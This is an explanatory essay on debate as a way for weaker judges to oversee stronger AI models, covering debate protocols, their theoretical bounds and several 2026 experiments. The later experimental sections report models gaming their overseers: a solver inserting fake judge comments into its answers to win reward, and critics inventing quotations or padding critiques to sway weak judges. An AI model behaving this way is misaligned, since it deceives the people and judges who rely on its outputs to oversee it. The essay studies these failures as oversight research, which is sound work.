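The protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that part, and if she got the direction right, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error. The protocol also rewards her for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

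Suppose Alice gives ten parts that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every part a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Whichever part Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it was only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the error among ten parts again in the next round, he will typically be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw that she can't locate either.

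If all ten parts are instead true and Bob gives the same probabilities, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but still off by only 10 points on each part, so Alice gains little by exposing him. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) accept that their protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must know the right answer for every part and use a *stable* split, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable split, so stability affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe it is.

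The first version of that paper contained a small flaw that made its main theorem wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other parts, instead of the probability of each part taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors.

The corrected theorem guarantees the right outcome only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, and the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

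### Checking 99 papers

The three who had found the error also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob object to the way Alice splits her claim. At each level of the debate:

1. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. By a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, her answers must imply the claim.
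2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to that part.

At the lowest level, a person judges the part that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

In their example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. Bob can have one of the 66 answers checked at random without knowing anything about the papers, and the check will find a wrong answer with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

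If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn it. A random check might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. Bob wins by showing that her claim is this fragile, without opening a paper. The same calculation works for other counts:

| Papers Alice counts as supporting | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one check finds an error, at least | Sensitivity ρ |
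|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers to win honestly. If only 55 support the claim, she can't, even though she is right about the majority.

The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. When the conclusion is wrong, 1/ρ is the highest chance of hitting an error that a random check can guarantee. To calculate ρ, Bob gives each part a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest sum of all the weights that meets this condition is ρ, and he checks each part with a probability of its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, Alice's errors form one of those sets, so he hits one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For the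 66 papers, any 17 reversals would overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The 33 papers that Alice doesn't count get no weight, because errors there could only strengthen her majority.

The weights can differ. Suppose the claim also requires that the list of papers be complete. An error about completeness would overturn the claim by itself, so that part gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to about 4.9. Bob then uses about a fifth of his checks on the list. Each further necessary condition adds another 1 to ρ.

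### Several levels

Whether a paper is correct is itself a hard question, so Alice may have to split that too. At each level Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of staying on the trail of an error. Over d levels, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least

ρ^−d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching the error is at least 1/64 per run. The chance of missing it in all n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 191. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts, the lowest level has 99³ = 970,299 claims, and a person has to judge no more than 191 of them.

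Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each question. Bob also follows the same procedure whatever Alice does. The guarantee for an honest Alice has a stricter requirement, which is that she answer every part correctly. If 60 papers support the claim and she says 66 do, her conclusion is right, but each run has a 6 in 66 chance of picking one of her mistakes.

The theory also assumes that human verdicts are consistent. Suppose the person at the lowest level is wrong 1% of the time. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time, so a single loss would be weak evidence that she is dishonest. The judge would need many more runs to compare loss rates, which would be 1% for an honest Alice and about 2.5% for a dishonest one who is caught at the minimum rate.

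Alice could also mislead by leaving something out. If she lists every remaining line of Debian's random number generator and says that each is correct, her answers may all be true, but the step from "these lines are correct" to "the program is secure" is flawed. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this step, and Alice loses if they can't. Their protocol therefore doesn't help people notice an omission in the split.

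### When every step must hold

In a proof, every step usually has to be right. Each step can then overturn the conclusion by itself, so each gets a weight of 1, and for q steps

ρ = q

If one step in a 99-step proof is false, a single random check has a 1 in 99 chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take 296 random checks, about three times as much work as reading the whole proof. If the proof had three nested levels of 99 parts each, a 95% chance would take about 2.9 million checks.

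Alice can get under Bob's limit by repeatedly halving the proof. Each split then has a ρ of only 2, but a proof with 1,024 steps needs ten levels, and multiplying 2 across ten levels gives 1,024 again. With a limit of 4 and three levels, she can defend a proof of up to 64 steps. A longer proof needs more levels or a higher limit, and either requires more runs.

Judging takes this much work only when nobody can see where the flaw is. If Bob can recognise the false step, he can point to it, as in the debate about primes, and one verdict is enough. Arguments that a single small flaw can overturn therefore take either the least work to judge or the most, depending on whether Bob can find the flaw.

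### The lower bound and the black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that reaches the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgments. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58, compared with the protocol's 191. The proof gives the checker every advantage. Bob is honest, works together with the judge and sees the whole tree of claims. But however they distribute their checks, some set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion lies where they seldom look.

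The bound treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning the checker can ask a question and get an answer but can't see how the answer was reached. The bound also counts the questions Bob asks the black box. In practice, Bob could often predict what a person would say, so most of the 58 judgments might take computing time rather than human time.

Much more might be possible if the checker could look inside the box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem, as long as the computation is fully specified. Li and colleagues find it implausible that this would work for people, because it would require something like reading the code of human judgment.

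Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a weaker assumption could make one query enough, even when the result depends on every answer. The assumption is that the answers in the box follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A single false answer therefore forces errors almost everywhere, and one random check will probably find an error.

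Any database can be extended in this way by adding points between the real entries. Human judgment is harder to extend, because the added points wouldn't correspond to questions that anyone could answer. Irving makes the related point that in prover-estimator debate, if Alice didn't have to know the answers to her own sub-claims, she could re-encode her argument like this and always appear to have plenty of independent evidence.

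Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for ordinary human judgment that uses spot checks, with one AI and no opponent. The result must stay the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. They suggest redundancy for this, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would reduce the effect of an occasional bad verdict, but it wouldn't make a single false step easier to find. If three people judge each of 99 necessary steps, overturning the conclusion requires reversing two of the three answers on some step, so each answer gets a weight of 1/2 and ρ rises from 99 to 148.5.

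### Whether fragile arguments deserve suspicion

Li and colleagues defend the limit on sensitivity by arguing that one should distrust any argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgment. They are right about that kind of evidence. Suppose people judge each part correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. If an argument needs all of its 99 parts, the chance that people judged every part correctly is only 37%. Such errors would almost never overturn a majority of 66 out of 99 papers, because people would have to misjudge at least 17 of the 66.

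The defence doesn't work in mathematics. The proof that √7 is not a fraction fails if any step is wrong, but the steps aren't fuzzy, and a reader can be practically certain of each one. Rejecting long proofs because one wrong step would overturn them would mean rejecting most of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for the mathematical sub-claims and debate for the fuzzier ones. People would still have to confirm that each formal statement expresses the sub-claim the argument needs.

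Code lies somewhere in between. A program's correctness can depend on a single `<`, so a claim that the program is secure is as fragile as a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice support her code with many tests, so that her argument doesn't depend on any single one. This works if a bug would make a good share of the tests fail. In Debian's OpenSSL, however, each key looked random when tested alone. A thousand such tests would have given Alice a stable argument, but only for the claim that individual keys look random. Security also required that an attacker couldn't list all the keys, and that depended on one line of code.

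Contracts are the hardest case for the defence. A single comma can change what one party owes, so the claim that a contract is sound depends on every clause. Lean can't settle what a clause means, because that is a matter of human judgment. It is reasonable to be suspicious of a claim that depends on every clause, but people still have to sign contracts, and adding clauses that say roughly the same thing doesn't make a contract robust. If Bob can't find the bad clause, the remaining option is the 2023 protocol, in which Alice justifies every passage in full and Bob reads all of it.

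## Debate in experiments: whether weaker judges find the flaw

In theory, a debater wins by pointing out the opponent's false step, and the judge can see that it is false. With real models, the debater may miss the flaw or invent one, and the judge may side with whoever sounds more convincing. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer to the judge with no opponent.

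The best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024 used questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and judges, while Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, with people and weaker models as judges. In both studies, judges chose the right answer more often after debate than after consultancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, programming and logic problems that weak judges could see in full. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that the consultants in these studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and that human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the evidence.

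When the judge can't see the text, a debater can win by quoting a line from it. But a small decisive flaw is usually visible to the judge, who has to recognise it as a flaw. In four studies from 2026, the researchers didn't hide a text from the judge.

### A critic against an answer in plain view

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that required working out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model answered each task, and the same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the answer. The solver and critic argued for two rounds before a weaker model gave the verdict. In the consultancy version, only the solver argued, for the answer it had chosen.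 All the errors were the solver's own mistakes rather than planted ones.

The approximate rates below follow from the error shares that Elasky and colleagues report. Each cell gives the judge's hit rate on wrong answers, then its false alarm rate on correct ones:

| Strong model and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 36%, 6% | 39%, 5% | 67%, 5% |
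| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 64%, 17% | 51%, 1% | 78%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60%, 35% | 30%, 4% | 53%, 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 60%, 5% | 58%, 7% | 58%, 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 68%, 21% | 62%, 16% | 57%, 12% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs. On the puzzles, the solver's explanation helped judges recognise correct answers, but it also convinced them of more wrong ones. Adding a critic undid much of that damage. Opus 4.5 still caught slightly fewer wrong answers after a debate than when it saw the answer alone, but its false alarms almost disappeared, so its d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.3. (The second figure depends on a single false alarm.)

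The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better at spotting wrong answers than the judges were alone, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic took part. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 31% of them in debate. These figures come from an AI model's ratings of the transcripts, which no human checked, but the drop is too large to be explained by wording.

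Two of the programs had small but decisive flaws. One was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. It reported that this was impossible only if `s < n`, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic stated the right minimum. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case neither debater had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a sum of 5.

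The other program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed out this exact case. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Both judges could have checked the disputed point by tracing a few lines. Not all the wrong answers were this close to correct. In one puzzle, the answer had 165 wrong cells in the grid, and a judge who heard only the solver still accepted it because the judge checked only the parts the solver had pointed to.

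Elasky and colleagues don't count how often a debate changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, but their totals give a minimum. Qwen3-4B accepted about 112 wrong answers when it was given only the answer and about 147 after a debate, so in at least 35 cases it was right without the debate and wrong with it. On the same problems, it wrongly rejected about 60 fewer correct answers after a debate, so the debate mostly made it accept more answers, both correct and wrong.

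Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B judged its own debates, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference for any pair that benefited from debate. A single critique, similar to those CriticGPT writes, produced nearly all the gain.

### Verdicts before and after

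In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as quantum computing or 3D-printed organs. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are from tests in which the researchers didn't tell it which belief to start with.

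| Judge | Right at first | Of these, talked out of it | Wrong at first | Of these, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| People, consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 162 | 17 (10%) | 28 | 5 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 162 | 22 (14%) | 30 | 7 (23%) |

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Under consultancy, people switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, as one would expect if many of them followed a consultant who argued for the false statement half the time. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

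The title overstates the difference between humans and AI. After debate, people and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned correct answers at almost the same rate. Claude corrected fewer of its errors, but it also started with 85% right, so it had far more correct answers to lose. If it had changed its answers at the human rates, its accuracy would still have fallen from 85% to about 81%. In the experiment it fell to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Results for other models varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47%.

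Most of the false statements were plainly different from the true ones. An exception was a pair about the supercomputer Frontier. One statement called it the first public "exascale" computer, and the other called it the first "petascale" one. The researchers told people not to use outside sources, so judges had to rely on what they knew and on which side's account was consistent.

The rules probably made the false side easier to refute. Each debater's arguments had to be consistent with a broad claim about the technology. In one debate, the debater defending a false statement about US aviation policy also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which its opponent could refute just by mentioning Concorde. A debater who accepted that Concorde existed and misstated a single date might have been much harder to catch.

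### Why a trained critic needs a word limit

The debaters in those two studies had no special training for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to win debates. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems, and learned from both roles. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

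Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by writing fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as closely as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

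This worked only after Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because long replies swayed the judge. When the critic nearly always wins, right and wrong solutions both receive almost no reward, so the solver learns little about mathematics.

A length limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. "For an input of zero, the program prints 4 instead of 1" takes a dozen words. Showing that an equation contradicts a convention from three pages earlier may require quoting both and explaining the connection. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't measure it. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, so tighter limits did little harm on average for these problems, but they could still have lowered accuracy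 on the few solutions with the subtlest errors.

The judge saw the whole solution and might have been able to solve the problem itself, since it got 67% of such problems right. But it was judging only the final answer, so if the critic showed that a step was false, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway, as it is in the faulty proof about √8. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the critic turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

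The critic's tactics depended on how well the judge could check them. Against the ordinary judge, it pointed out steps that were actually missing, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, which rarely won a majority of the verdicts. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge.

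Rebuttals made no difference in the study by Elasky and colleagues, probably because the critic was free to agree and had not been rewarded for winning. Rebuttals help more when the critic has learned to present weak objections as strong ones.

### Letting the models settle their dispute

If rewarding debaters for winning encourages bluffing, one alternative is to stop rewarding wins. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models that disagreed to find the truth together. In each round, both models identified the *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depended on. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker model then chose an answer.

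On each of the 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, exactly one of the two models was right at first. Judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates in which neither model could change its answer. The difference of 12.9 percentage points is the average over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two judges.

Choosing randomly between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and always choosing the stronger model's would have scored 64.6%. Discussion scored higher than the stronger model in one pair (67.6% against 64.9%) but lower in the other (56.5% against 64.4%).

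The judge also had little effect on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. In the detailed results for one judge, GPT-4o-mini, it accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607 and had to settle a dispute only 12 times. So the method mainly tests whether two strong models can correct each other. When the model with the right answer switches to the wrong one, the judge receives the same wrong answer from both. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*, and they assume that the models are honest. With a stronger judge, debate did about three points better than discussion for one pair of models.

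These judges probably couldn't have checked most cruxes, since they answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own. The wrong answers came from the models' own mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues don't say how close those answers were to being right. They also didn't ask judges for a verdict before and after each debate, so we don't know how many correct opinions the debates reversed.

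### Exposing flaws or rewarding persuasion

None of the four studies breaks down its results by how subtle the flaw was, but they do provide evidence on the broader dispute over whether debate exposes flaws or rewards the more persuasive side.

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, false alarms stayed level or fell when a critic joined, for the three pairs that benefited. If only persuasion mattered, false alarms should have risen along with hits. Among people, debate corrected 19 wrong opinions and turned four right ones wrong, although the same model wrote both sides' arguments. That difference is hard to explain unless the truth was easier to defend.

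In some cases, too, judges seemed to have been persuaded to accept a wrong answer when the answer key was at fault. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed their tests when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues trace this to faulty tests and unclear tasks. One task asked for a list of dates from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but the test required nine dates. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's decision to accept them was recorded as a mistake.

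The evidence for persuasion is strongest where the judge is weak or the debater was trained to win. The unlimited critic won through length, and the weakened judge believed invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments by Wells and colleagues in which a trained critic exploited the judge with spurious complaints, even as the solver became more accurate. In another test, they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly. A version trained to give the verdict itself did learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which suggests that recognising a flaw and convincing a judge of it are different skills.

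Discussion among judges can also lead them away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start with opposing beliefs. After a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

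The results suggest that debate exposes flaws when the judge tests the objection, but rewards persuasion when the judge takes it on trust. A judge's general ability only roughly predicts which will happen. Judging from the transcripts, a flaw's small size need not keep the judge from finding it if the critic can offer a quick test. The condition `s < n` is a tiny error, but a tree with three nodes exposes it. A critic of Debian's altered OpenSSL could have proposed generating two keys under the same process ID and comparing them. A judge able to run the program would have seen the result at once, while one who could only read the diff would have had to decide whether to believe the critic.
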